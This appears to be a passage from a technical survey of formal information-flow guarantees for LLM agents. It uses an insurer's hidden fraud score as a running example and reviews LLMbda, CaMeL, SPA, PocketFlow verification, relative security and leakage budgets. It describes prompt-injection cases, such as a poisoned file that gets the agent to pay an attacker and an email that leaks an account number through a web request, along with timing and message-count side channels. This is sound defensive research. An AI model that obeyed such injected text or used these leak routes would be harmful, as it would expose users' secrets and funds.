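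Two commands keep this from making everything secret. *Fork* makes a temporary copy of the conversation, runs part of the program in it, and then restores the original. *Clear* empties the conversation. Suppose the letter agent also has to write a note to the investigators about the score. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, gives the model the score there, and receives the note. The note is secret, but the original conversation is still public because it never contained the score, so the agent can write the claimant's letter in it. A program can express the dual-LLM pattern with these two commands, whereas CaMeL and FIDES build it into the system.

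LLMbda deals with untaken branches by stopping the program when it would add a message to a public conversation from inside a secret branch. For example, a program might tell the model to "be careful with this claim" only if the score is above 32. If LLMbda allowed this and made the conversation secret, the conversation would be secret after a score of 57 and public after a score of 20, just like $y$ in the earlier example.

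### What the theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues prove that every program in LLMbda satisfies *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. The definition has to allow for random replies and for runs that stop or never finish. Let $\mu_s(o)$ be the probability that a run with score $s$ finishes with a result that looks like $o$ to the claimant. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the rest is the probability of not finishing. The theorem guarantees that for any two scores $s$ and $s'$ there is a single set of probabilities $\omega$ such that

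$$\mu_s(o) \le \omega(o), \qquad \mu_{s'}(o) \le \omega(o) \quad \text{for all } o, \qquad \sum_o \omega(o) \le 1$$

Suppose that with a score of 20, the agent asks for documents in 30% of runs and sends a standard letter in the other 70%. With a score of 50, it asks for documents in 30%, sends the letter in 60% and fails to finish in 10%. The definition allows this, because $\omega$ can assign 30% to asking and 70% to the letter. If the agent instead asked in 40% of runs with a score of 50 and sent the letter in 60%, $\omega$ would need to assign at least 40% to asking and 70% to the letter. That adds up to 110%, so no LLMbda program can behave this way while its output is labeled public.

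If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be equal, which is ordinary probabilistic noninterference. Otherwise, the theorem limits how far apart they can be:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_o |\mu_s(o) - \mu_{s'}(o)| \le \frac{d_s + d_{s'}}{2}$$

where $d_s$ is the probability that a run with score $s$ doesn't finish. In the permitted example, both sides are 5%. An insurer whose runs almost always finish therefore gets a guarantee close to full noninterference.

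The proof uses a second interpreter that replaces every computation with an empty value as soon as its label becomes secret. This interpreter never uses the score, so it produces the same distribution $\omega$ for all 64 scores. Skipping computations can only help a run finish, so each visible result is at least as probable under $\omega$ as in the real system.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the language model's behavior. It holds even if the model's replies are designed to leak the score, because the labels restrict what the surrounding program can do with those replies. The theorem can therefore cover all inputs even though nobody can certify the model.

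Garby and colleagues wrote the definitions, the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The interpreter is the harness that calls the language model. They also proved that if the model's replies follow fixed probabilities given the conversation so far, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the noninterference theorem describes. Anyone who wants to know CaMeL's labelling rules, by contrast, has to work them out from its Python code.

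The theorem still depends on the insurer to label its data. If the database returns the score without a label, LLMbda treats it as public and trusted. The theorem compares results but not the time they take. It also models the agent's data and tools as parts of the program, while a real insurer has outside databases and email servers. Finally, it covers only one run at a time. If an employee restarts the agent whenever a letter fails to appear, that creates a retry loop outside the tracking, much like the one around CaMeL.

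### How two attacks succeeded despite the theorem

To test LLMbda on realistic work, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori. Its retry loop is inside the tracked program, so if an error message from a failed attempt depends on untrusted data, a plan written after reading the message is untrusted too. Randori therefore practises on invented data, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. Once a plan works there, the model writes a final version, which runs once on the real data.

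The plan may also *endorse* data, which means relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. Some tasks need this. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the account number has to come from the file, but the payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers. The model writes the endorsements into the plan before it sees any outside data. An endorsement in code generated from untrusted data has no effect, because its result is never more trusted than the branch it runs in.

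Garby and colleagues prove that secrets stay protected however the program endorses data and whatever untrusted input an attacker supplies. Their theorem does not cover the trustworthiness of the endorsed data, because the purpose of endorsement is to give up that protection.

Randori was tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. Each of 16 tasks was run three times per model under each of 9 attacks, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. The attacker succeeded in two runs, both with GPT-5.2 and both on the same task with the same attack. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file's contents and paid the attacker.

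The theorem wasn't violated, because no secret leaked and the plan had deliberately trusted the file. Without endorsement, LLMbda blocks both the attack and the legitimate payment. Telling the two apart would require judging whether the request in the file looks genuine, which labels don't record. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's evaluation had one successful attack of the same kind, which the CaMeL paper excluded from the attacks the system was meant to stop.

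Two in 1,296 also makes the labels look more decisive than they were. In 873 of the runs, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat it. The labels could have mattered in the other 423 runs, but these repeat only 47 combinations of task and attack. The attacks were attempts to trigger actions, so the results are little evidence of whether Randori would protect something like the fraud score, and the evidence for that is the theorem.

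### What enforcement costs

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the same tasks using two of the models, with CaMeL's policy checks on and off. The table shows how many of 48 runs completed the user's task when there was no attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 (75%) | 36 (75%) | 31 (65%) |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 30 (63%) | 26 (54%) |
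| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 (67%) | – | 34 (71%) |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 (38%) | – | 18 (38%) |

Randori, which always enforces its labels, did about as well as CaMeL without enforcement and about twice as well as CaMeL with enforcement. With only 16 different tasks, the 95% intervals extend 19 to 27 percentage points either way, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

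The comparison with the full version of CaMeL isn't quite fair, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. In its published tool list, Randori marks only the file reader's output as untrusted, so the descriptions of incoming bank transfers, which strangers can write, would count as trusted. Some of Randori's advantage may come from checking less. But Randori had to write its plans in a language that no model had seen in training, while CaMeL's planner could use Python.

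CaMeL did need its checks, because a few attacks got through with them off, including two that the dual-LLM pattern should have stopped by itself. In those two, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file contained. The plan was fixed before the model read the file, but the file's author could still decide which tools it called.

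Other systems also complete fewer tasks when their policies are on. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules in the programming language Haskell. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 workplace chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. Many ordinary requests require an agent to act on what an outsider wrote, which a strict rule about trust forbids.

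Label tracking might block less of the insurer's useful work if secrecy is its only concern. The letter agent has no legitimate use for the fraud score, so a rule that keeps the score out of letters doesn't block any work the agent should be doing. A rule against acting on untrusted text would be far more restrictive, because the claimant's account of the burst pipe is untrusted and the whole letter depends on it.

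### Labels that outlast a task

An agent with a memory can lose track of labels between tasks. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that reads an invoice on Monday, saves its details and gets a request on Tuesday to pay it. If the memory stores the account number without its label, the agent will trust text that came from an outsider. A summary of the fraud score could lose its label in the same way if the agent writes it for an investigator on Monday and finds it again on Friday, when a clerk requests a letter.

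SPA stores each result as a value, its label and a description of what it is. When the planner plans a later task, it receives only the description, which it wrote before any tool ran and which therefore can't contain anything the tools returned. If the new plan uses the stored result, SPA restores the value with its original label, so the result remains as secret as it was in the earlier task.

SPA also checks the whole plan before running any of it, examining both branches of each condition under the label of the data being tested. If a plan encloses a checklist only for high scores, SPA rejects it whether the score is 20 or 57, so the rejection reveals nothing about the score. The untaken-branch program can't be written in SPA's planning language, because a plan can't assign a new value to an existing variable and nothing defined inside a branch is available after it. The planner never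 receives a reason for a rejection or a chance to try again, which rules out a loop like CaMeL's. But Girrens and Wang give no noninterference theorem for the design.

SPA was tested with GPT-5.4 nano on all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Each task was then split into a series of requests so that later requests depended on stored results. The attacks were the benchmark's usual injections, with 949 runs for each configuration.

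| Tasks | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Series of requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Series of requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. They prevented very few attacks because planning everything in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. (The 0.2% includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.) With the checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of single-request runs, typically because a plan passed data from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted input. Memory wasn't the obstacle, since a later plan that needed a result stored by an earlier request retrieved it 90% of the time with the checks on and 95% with them off.

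These figures don't show that the labels are unnecessary. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests delayed attacks, in which a stored value becomes dangerous only when a later task uses it. Even when they let the planner read the stored values directly, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. A suite built around poisoned memories might show a larger benefit from the labels.

SPA gives each stored result a single label. If one lookup at the insurer returns the claim file and the fraud score together, the whole result is labeled secret, and SPA will reject any plan that uses it for a letter to the claimant. Girrens and Wang suggest labels for individual fields as future work. Until SPA has them, the insurer would have to fetch the score in a separate lookup that the letter agent never makes.

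## Proving properties of the software around the model

LLMbda's theorem holds for every language model because it concerns only the program around the model. Engineers can apply the same strategy to an ordinary harness by assuming that the model may output anything and proving that the harness still satisfies its rule. This avoids certifying the model itself, a problem that is co-NP-complete in general.

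The precedent comes from operating system kernels, which control each program's access to memory and devices. In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small kernel, enforces a form of noninterference between the programs it separates. The proof covers the kernel's nearly 9,000 lines of C code and holds however the programs behave. It assumes a suitable configuration and a correct compiler, hardware and start-up code, and it doesn't cover timing.

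Such a kernel could keep the investigators' software and the letter agent apart. But it does not distinguish a fraud score from other data, so if the insurer lets the agent query the claims database and the database returns the score, the kernel will deliver it. The insurer therefore also needs to prove something about the harness.

### Every action the model could choose

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the strategy to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. PocketFlow represents a task as a graph of steps, and the action each step returns determines which step runs next. Moon and Varshney verified this loop in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a written specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them.

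The Dafny code represents the language model as a procedure with a return type but no body. The proof can rely only on the procedure returning some value of the type *Action*, so it must hold for every such value. Verification researchers call this a *havoc oracle*. The type has four kinds of action. The rule is that the agent may read files only in its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If the model returns an action that would read a file elsewhere, the harness must refuse it.

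The guarantee "for every possible AI output" therefore covers every action that the type can express, in any order and with any file path, but not the text from which ordinary code extracts the action. Moon and Varshney assume that this code produces a value of the right type. If it misreads the model's text, the agent may do the wrong thing, but the harness still checks the resulting action against the rule.

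The method works for *boundary-enforceable* rules, which refer only to the action, its arguments, its effect and the state of the system. A rule that letters must be truthful is not boundary-enforceable, because truthfulness depends on what the words mean.

The proof compares two descriptions of the harness. The abstract description contains only what matters to the rule, while the concrete one describes how the loop operates. Let $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ mean that a step obeys the rule, where $s$ is the state before the step, $a$ is the model's action, $e$ is the effect and $s'$ is the state afterwards. Moon and Varshney show three things:

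1. The two descriptions start in matching states.
2. From matching states, every concrete step has a matching abstract step, with the same action, a corresponding effect and matching states afterwards.
3. If the abstract step obeys its version of $\Pi$, the concrete step obeys its own.

For any sequence of actions the model might choose, the first two points let us build an abstract run with the same actions, one step at a time. Dafny has separately proved that the abstract description obeys the rule for every sequence of actions, so by the third point the concrete one does too. This technique is called *refinement*.

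Suppose the insurer's rule is that each letter may go only to the claimant whose file was open when the agent wrote it. The abstract description needs little more than the open claim and a send action that does nothing if the recipient is wrong. The concrete harness might also retry failed deliveries. If a retry used the address from whichever claim was open by then, the letter could go to the wrong claimant. The engineers would discover this when the second or third point failed, even if no test had triggered a retry.

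Moon and Varshney tried the method on two small agents, one that reads files and one that answers questions from retrieved documents. Dafny accepted every final proof and took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. They haven't yet tried frameworks with dozens of actions. A general-purpose action, such as running any shell command, would weaken the guarantee, because a rule about which actions the agent may take does little to restrict what the command does.

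### If the model has read the score

A rule like PocketFlow's wouldn't protect the fraud score. Sending a letter is an approved action and the claimant is an approved recipient, so the rule would allow a letter that reveals the score. $\Pi$ also concerns one step of one run, whereas noninterference compares multiple runs.

A proof about two runs needs a different assumption about the model. If the model could return anything in each run independently, the two letters might differ even if the model had never seen the score, and no harness that sends the model's letters could pass. We can instead treat the model as an unknown function $m$ of the text it receives. (For a model that samples its words, $m$ gives the probability of each reply.) Let $h(x,s)$ be the text that the harness assembles from the permitted inputs $x$ and the score $s$. If the harness sends the reply unchanged, the claimant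 sees

$$O(x,s) = m(h(x,s))$$

If the harness assembles the same text under every score, then for any model $m$, the claimant sees the same letter under every score. But if two scores produce different texts, some possible $m$ writes a different letter for each score. Instructing the model to keep the score secret doesn't help, because the proof has to cover models that ignore the instruction. Once an unrestricted model has read the score, we have to assume that anything it writes may reveal it.

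The insurer can therefore withhold the score from the model or control what leaves afterwards. To withhold it, the engineers have to prove that $h$ doesn't depend on $s$, which requires checking the ordinary code behind every lookup, memory and tool result that can enter the context window.

Controlling the output is hard because a filter misses hints, and even a choice between two standard letters can reveal one bit of the score. To stop the leak completely, the harness has to determine the letter without using the model's reply, for instance by filling in a template from the claim file.

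The formula also assumes that only the model's input affects its reply. The experiments with batched prompts showed that other requests in the same batch can change a reply. If one of those requests contained the score, the score could in principle affect the letter even though the letter's own prompt didn't contain it.

### From closed calls to a closed program

Withholding the score has to work for every program the agent might run, including code the model writes during the task. This is easier to show if, as Yi and colleagues claim, an agent is evidence-closed when it reaches the world only through evidence-closed calls and starts with no information about the particular world. Their proof also requires the agent to make its calls one at a time and its random seeds to be independent of the world.

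The claim follows from comparing two worlds that differ only in a hidden fact. The program starts in both with the same memory and seeds, so its first call is the same. Because the call is closed, it returns the same result in both worlds, so the second call is also the same, and so on. The worlds can still differ physically, but the program's decisions can differ only after that difference has become evidence.

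At the insurer, the two worlds could be copies of the claims database that differ only in the burst pipe claim's score. Suppose the agent can only look up the claim, look up the policy and send a letter. If each of these calls behaves the same way in both copies, every program limited to them will send the same letters in both, including programs that nobody has written yet. The argument fails with the tool that encloses a checklist for high scores, because that tool can behave differently in the two copies.

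Yi and colleagues give a short written proof but haven't used a proof assistant to connect it to their code. To show that the real calls are closed, they list what each one reads and rely on the paired-world tests described earlier. The proof extends the guarantee from the calls to every program that uses them, but it depends on their having checked each call correctly.

### Counting only the leaks an agent adds

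Noninterference rejects useful agents such as the calendar assistant, and declassification allows them only if someone writes a rule for what the agent may release. Dongol proposes *relative security*, which needs no such rule and compares the agent with a reference agent. Both agents follow the same plan, which the system fixes before reading any untrusted text, and the same monitor allows or denies their requests. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text.

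A leak is a pair of runs with different secrets in which the attacker does the same thing but sees something different. An agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent also has a leak with the same two secrets. Each of the reference agent's two runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the agent's corresponding run, but the attacker's messages may be different.

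The simplest example is Leaky Summariser. A user asks an agent to summarise an email, and the plan is to look up the user's account number, read the email and show the user a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, although the plan doesn't require it. An attacker wrote the email, and an instruction in it causes the model to put the account number into a web request the attacker can see. If we run the agent with two different account numbers and the same email, the attacker sees two different requests. The reference agent never makes a web request, so the attacker sees nothing in either run. The agent isn't relatively secure, because it leaks the account number and the reference agent doesn't.

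A disproof like this also serves as a test, because it specifies two secrets, one attacker input and the observation that differs. An engineer can run the example, repair the monitor and check that the difference has disappeared. The test should use a scripted model that obeys the instruction, since a real model might ignore it. The other half of the disproof, that the reference agent can't produce the same leak with *any* attacker input, still needs a logical argument.

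The repair in this case is a fence: the monitor withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that this works for every plan if the fence covers all the tools an injected instruction can call and the monitor never gives them back. If the agent instead reads the email and then a secret before losing the tool, an injected call can send the secret first. Withdrawing the tool just before the agent reads the secret still leaves data already in memory exposed.

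The theorem applies to an observer who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. It also assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, and that the model follows injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover a model whose timing in following them depends on the secret. These assumptions are more restrictive than PocketFlow's, which treats the model as an unconstrained oracle.

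Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove verdicts for 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdicts for the other six depend on what the attacker can see or how the model behaves. Most of the secure verdicts cover only the attack in their own example.

Relative security accepts every leak that the plan already has, which is a serious limitation for the insurer because the plan includes the model's intended work. If a well-behaved model asks for receipts because the score is high, the reference agent does the same, and this leak doesn't count. The insurer would also have to limit what the plan reveals. Suppose the insurer proves that the reference agent reveals at most $D(s)$, the part of the score that the rule allows to be revealed. A relatively secure agent then also reveals at most $D(s)$, because any further leak would have to be a leak of the reference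 agent too.

The basic definition also doesn't measure *how much* the attacker learns. Adapting an example of Dongol's, suppose the plan lets a correspondent guess the fraud score once and replies "right" or "wrong". The correspondent could tell any two scores apart by guessing one of them. The definition therefore counts an agent as relatively secure even if an injection makes it send the full score, although the plan answers only one yes-or-no question. Dongol also defines a stricter version that fixes the reference agent's guess without looking at the score. If the guess is 20, the reference agent can't distinguish 50 from 57, so the stricter version rejects the agent that sends the score.

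### Rules a program can analyse

Verification tools can't answer every question about a rule, even if they ignore the language model. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a gate that checks each action before it takes effect and must stop every violation without interfering with any run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a rule exactly when every violation becomes definite after finitely many actions and the gate can recognise the acceptable histories.

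The gate can enforce a daily limit on payments or a ban on sending messages after the user withdraws permission, but not a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. It can't take back a payment if the confirmation never arrives, and blocking the payment would disrupt runs in which the confirmation would have arrived. Ray's rules also exclude noninterference, because they concern single runs.

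The theorem assumes that the gate can correctly answer any question the rule refers to, such as whether an email contains personal data. In practice, another model often has to judge this. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which described attacks. When Ray set the judges' thresholds to guarantee they would miss at most 5% of attacks, every judge blocked everything. This was unavoidable because each half of the data had at most 18 attacks, and the standard method needs at least 19 for a 5% guarantee. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. A rule that no letter may "hint at the score" would depend on the same kind of judge.

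Engineers may also want to know whether a rule can ever block anything, because a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray shows that this question is undecidable for a sufficiently expressive rule language, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case. A language is expressive enough if its rules can use two counters that go up, go down and can be tested for zero, because such rules can simulate any computer program. A general rule checker would then have to solve the halting problem, which is the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops.

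The question becomes decidable if the rules use only counters that never go down and compare each one with a fixed number. For a limit of three letters a day, the checker doesn't need to distinguish four letters from four thousand. It also needs to find only one claimant who could exceed the limit, however many claimants there are. The analysis is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, though it may take a very long time. Rules of this kind can express both daily limits and bans after permission is withdrawn.

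### Keeping the future out of past decisions

A similar restriction works for a leakage problem in finance. In a backtest, traders run a strategy on historical data to see how it would have performed. The result is meaningless if a simulated decision uses information from after its date, which traders call look-ahead. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, treats everything that becomes available after time $t$ as protected from the decision at $t$. If two sets of data $I$ and $I'$ agree on everything available by $t$, the decision must be the same:

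$$\text{if } I \approx_t I', \text{ then } \mathrm{decision}_t(I) = \mathrm{decision}_t(I')$$

A simulated decision may use only information that was available by its simulated date. Information can become available long after the period it describes. Suppose a company publishes its profit for January to March on 10 May and corrects it on 20 August. A decision simulated for 1 June may use the original figure but not the correction, although both describe the same three months.

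Fonseca's checker labels each piece of data with the time it became available. A result calculated from several pieces gets the latest of their times, and a decision at $t$ passes only if everything it depends on was available by $t$. The checker does this before the program runs. A program can't get around it by giving the corrected profit an earlier date, because the checker also tracks where the number came from.

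The check is quick, taking time proportional to the program's size as long as the expressions for availability stay simple. But it applies only if availability times don't depend on the data values. Otherwise, deciding whether a program is free of look-ahead is also undecidable. A program could simulate a computer one step a day and use tomorrow's price in today's decision only after the simulated computer stops, so it would look ahead if and only if that computer ever stops. A search can eventually find a leak if there is one, but no general method can confirm that there is none.

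Even with the restriction, the checker rejects some programs that have no look-ahead, though any program that passes is guaranteed to have none. The checker assumes that any calculation may reveal its inputs, so it rejects a program that subtracts a future price from itself, even though the result is always zero. Fonseca compared the checker with two kinds of test on 53 programs.

| Method | Leaks missed, out of 33 | Clean programs rejected, out of 20 |
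|---|---|---|
| Fonseca's checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two runs with different future data | 18 | 0 |
| Comparing shifted windows of data | 33 | 0 |

Fonseca designed these programs to be difficult, so the table doesn't estimate how often real tests fail. Some programs, for example, leak only on dates that the two-run test doesn't sample. The 15 rejections come from programs whose calculations cancel or ignore the future value, and such programs may be much rarer in practice. The checker uses the availability times that the data sources supply without verifying them.

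The insurer would face the same problem if it tested its agent on last year's claims. A claim file may now contain receipts that arrived after the date of the letter the agent has to write, and the agent shouldn't be able to use them.

If the trading program uses a language model, checking the code isn't enough, because the model may have learned about later events during training, even if the program gives it only data from before the decision. That would violate the condition that the agent's starting memory must not depend on the world. The condition is easy to meet in a newly generated Minecraft world, but harder to meet in a backtest, where the world is our own recent past and the model's training data may describe it.

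### From the verified model to the deployed system

Each of these proofs concerns a mathematical model of a system, and the deployed system can leak even if the proof is correct.

The specification may be wrong, as it was for PocketFlow's retrieval agent. The template for the safety rule had no field for what that agent retrieves. When Moon and Varshney gave the specification-writing model the agent's code, it left the closest field unused. The resulting rule required every item on a list to be permitted, but the list was always empty, so any program would satisfy the rule. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic checks meant to catch poor ones. Without the code, the model used the closest field to represent the retrieval and wrote a rule that did restrict the agent. The insurer could make a similar mistake by proving that no field called "fraud score" reaches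 the model when the database also stores the score under "risk index".

A proof assistant can't catch this kind of error, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the given statement. Claude Code helped generate Dongol's proofs and Isabelle checked them all, but people still had to compare each definition and theorem in Isabelle with the version in the paper.

The model may also leave out something that an observer can see. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and the monitor allows one message with that text. An injected instruction tries to send a private value. If the value differs from the approved text, the monitor blocks it and the planned reply goes out later. If they are the same, the injected message goes out first and the monitor blocks the planned one. The recipient gets the same message either way, so its contents reveal nothing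 about the private value. But the message arrives earlier when the two match, so an observer who also sees the timing learns whether the private value is the same as the approved text.

The number of messages can also leak information. Dongol's definition for observers without timing information compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. So if one secret causes an extra message and another doesn't, the difference doesn't count as a leak under this definition, although a real recipient could notice it.

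Finally, the deployed system contains code outside the proof. PocketFlow's guarantee holds only if every external effect goes through the verified actions. A library that opens its own network connection would bypass them, and so could a flaw in Python or the operating system. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts what its software can reach. Dongol's theorems also require that a new session clears everything the model has retained from untrusted text, and that outsiders can't write to sources the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers would violate the second requirement.

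The proof does not cover the insurer's letter-sending tool. Engineers could verify every line of the harness, and the tool would still use its own database login to read the score and would still enclose the checklist.

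## When some information must be released

The checklist reveals something about the score unintentionally, because nobody noticed the connection. When the score is 49 or more, the insurer has to send a notice that investigators have taken over the claim, and this notice reveals something about the score by design.

A rule for such a deliberate release, or declassification, must specify what the insurer releases, who decides to release it, and who receives it. Here the claimant may learn whether the claim is under review, but not the score. The harness decides by comparing the score with 49, and only that claimant gets the answer. If claimants could choose the threshold, they could ask whether the score is above 40, then above 50, and soon work out the score. Sending the notice to the plumber who repaired the pipe would also be a leak, even though the same words are fine in the claimant's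 letter.

### How much one answer gives away

A release that follows the rule still tells the claimant something about the score. Researchers in quantitative information flow measure how much. A common measure is min-entropy, which depends on how easily someone could guess the secret in one try:

$$H_\infty(S) = -\log_2 \max_s \Pr[S = s]$$

With 64 equally likely scores, the best guess is right 1 time in 64, so the min-entropy is 6 bits. If a letter raises that chance to 1 in 16, the min-entropy falls to 4 bits and the letter has leaked 2 bits. Each leaked bit doubles the chance of a correct guess.

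| Question the letter answers | Best guess after "yes" | Best guess after "no" | Average over all 64 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the score 33 or more? | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 | 2 in 64 |
| Is the score 49 or more? | 1 in 16 | 1 in 48 | 2 in 64 |
| Is the score 57? | Certain | 1 in 63 | 2 in 64 |

The average is always 2 in 64 because the claimant can guess one score after "yes" and another after "no", and is right if the true score is either of them. In general, a message with $k$ possible versions raises the average chance to at most $k$ in 64.

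Six yes-or-no answers can identify the score if each one halves the range of possible scores. For the burst pipe claim, the answers to "33 or more?", "49 or more?" and "57 or more?" are yes, and the answers to "61 or more?", "59 or more?" and "58 or more?" are no, so the score must be 57.

The last row of the table shows why an average can mislead. Most claimants would learn almost nothing from the answer, but those with a score of 57 would learn their exact score. Anyone setting a leakage limit therefore has to specify whether it applies on average or in every case.

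### Why the costs must add up

An insurer would not answer six yes-or-no questions about a claimant's fraud score, but its ordinary letters might reveal the same information. Suppose scores run from 1 to 64, and the agent requests documents at 33 or more, sends a review notice at 49 or more and arranges a home visit at 57 or more. A claimant who knows these thresholds and gets all three letters over three months has narrowed the 64 possible scores to 8. Each letter added only one bit of information, so a limit of one bit per letter, or per session, would have allowed all three. It would also have allowed three more like them, which would be enough to identify the exact score.

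Measuring each letter separately and adding the results doesn't work either. The document request alone would reveal 1 bit, the notice 2 and the home visit 3, which adds up to 6. Together they reveal only 3, because the visit implies the other two. The sum can also be too low. Suppose one letter contains the score plus a random number, wrapping around after 64, and a later letter contains the random number. Neither letter alone reveals anything about the score, but together they reveal it.

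The costs add up correctly if each one is measured against what the recipient already has. If $M_i$ is the recipient's best chance of guessing the secret after $i$ releases, then

$$\log_2 \frac{M_n}{M_0} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{M_i}{M_{i-1}}$$

because the intermediate terms cancel. To use this, the insurer needs a running total for each score that continues from one session to the next and covers everyone who might compare letters.

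### A budget that a program enforces

*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) adds a running total of disclosure to an agent's harness. A language model, fine-tuned from Qwen-3.5-9B, marks the parts of each outgoing message that touch protected fields. For each part, it proposes sending the text unchanged, making it less precise, replacing it with a template, blacking it out or removing it. The model can't authorise anything; an ordinary program, the verifier, checks the proposal against written rules. The verifier also uses a table to score how much each part reveals and multiplies the score by 1, 2 or 4, depending on how far the insurer trusts the recipient. If the new total would exceed the budget, the verifier looks for a less revealing version or refuses to send the message.

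In Xie and Li's example, an agent with a budget of 4 bits buys a plane ticket. Sending the passenger's name uses 1.2 bits and the date of birth 1.4. The airline's weight is 1, so the purchase uses 2.6 bits and goes through. Sending the same details to a recipient with a weight of 2 would use 5.2 bits, so the verifier would block it. These bit values are placeholders, and they look far too low. Revealing an exact date of birth would use more than 14 bits under Xie and Li's own formula if 20,000 dates were equally likely.

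Xie and Li prove that the total of the recorded costs never exceeds the budget, whatever any language model does. The proof is short because the verifier refuses every message that would take the total over the budget. It does not establish whether the recorded costs are correct.

They rely on calibration to make the table's leakage estimates high enough. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3.5-27B guess secrets from released text, and set each estimate at a 95% upper confidence bound on how much the text improved the guesses. The estimates were high enough in 96.6% of cases with these two models, but in only 92.1% with two stronger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the shortfalls were small, averaging 0.06 bits, and a safety margin with a further check raised the figure to 95.3%. A recipient with a better model, or inside knowledge of the insurer's thresholds, could still learn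 more than the table allows for.

The marking model can also make mistakes, so the verifier charges the highest rate for anything left unmarked. Without this precaution, average leakage in the tests rose from 0.31 to 2.18 bits. Even with it, 1.7% of attacks designed to cause a wrong label got that label past the verifier, which can make the charge too low.

The main test used 500 synthetic tasks with five runs each. Agents using OCELOT completed 91.3% of them and leaked 0.31 bits on average, compared with 62.3% and 0.52 bits for CaMeL, which can only release a field in full or withhold it. On 200 tasks that people wrote and labelled independently of OCELOT's rules, OCELOT completed 85.4% and leaked 0.61 bits. Leakage here is what the two stronger models could infer, excluding disclosure to recipients the task required, such as the airline.

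At the insurer, a 4-bit budget would still let a claimant's chance of guessing the score rise from 1 in 64 to 1 in 4. The budget also covers only one task, so next month's letter would start with a new budget unless the insurer kept a running total for each score. A request for receipts contains nothing about the score for the model to mark, so it would probably use none of the budget unless the insurer's rules treated the request itself as sensitive.

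### Getting past a block

An agent that works under labels has a different problem with the review notice. Once it has read the investigators' record, its context is off limits to the claimant, so every letter it tries to send fails the label check. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that nothing the agent reads afterwards can clear the block, because reading can only make the label more restrictive. When the paper's system blocks a call, it lists the ways to proceed that the policy permits.

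The notice could be sent in three ways. An approved piece of code, called a sanitizer, could reduce the record to "under review" or "not under review". A supervisor could approve this exact letter to this exact recipient, for one use. Or the agent could read the record in a temporary branch of the conversation that returns only a yes or no in a preset format, then discard the branch. APPA can also instruct the agent to complete a missing step first, such as logging the review.

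The fixed format limits how much the branch can return, but the answer may still be false, since hostile text in the branch could turn a yes into a no. It may also be confidential. Kravchenko and colleagues leave whoever configures the system to judge whether the answer is true and whether it can be made public.

APPA would also have stopped the checklist, provided engineers had declared that the sending tool reads the score. Before a tool runs, APPA computes the label that the call would produce, so a tool that reads a secret and sends something in the same step fails the check before it reads anything. But APPA relies on the engineers' declaration to determine what a tool reads. If they forgot to declare that the sending tool reads the score, the letter and its checklist would go out.

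The theorems guarantee that a call that fails a release check goes ahead only if that exact call is approved. The approval can't be reused, and the language model can't widen what an approver is allowed to permit. Kravchenko and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of authorised and audited release, not general noninterference. The guarantee depends on correct declarations, sanitizers and enforcement code. It also doesn't measure how much information is released, so a supervisor could approve six letters that together reveal the score. However, a rule can refer to the log of past actions, so the insurer could allow a particular release only once.

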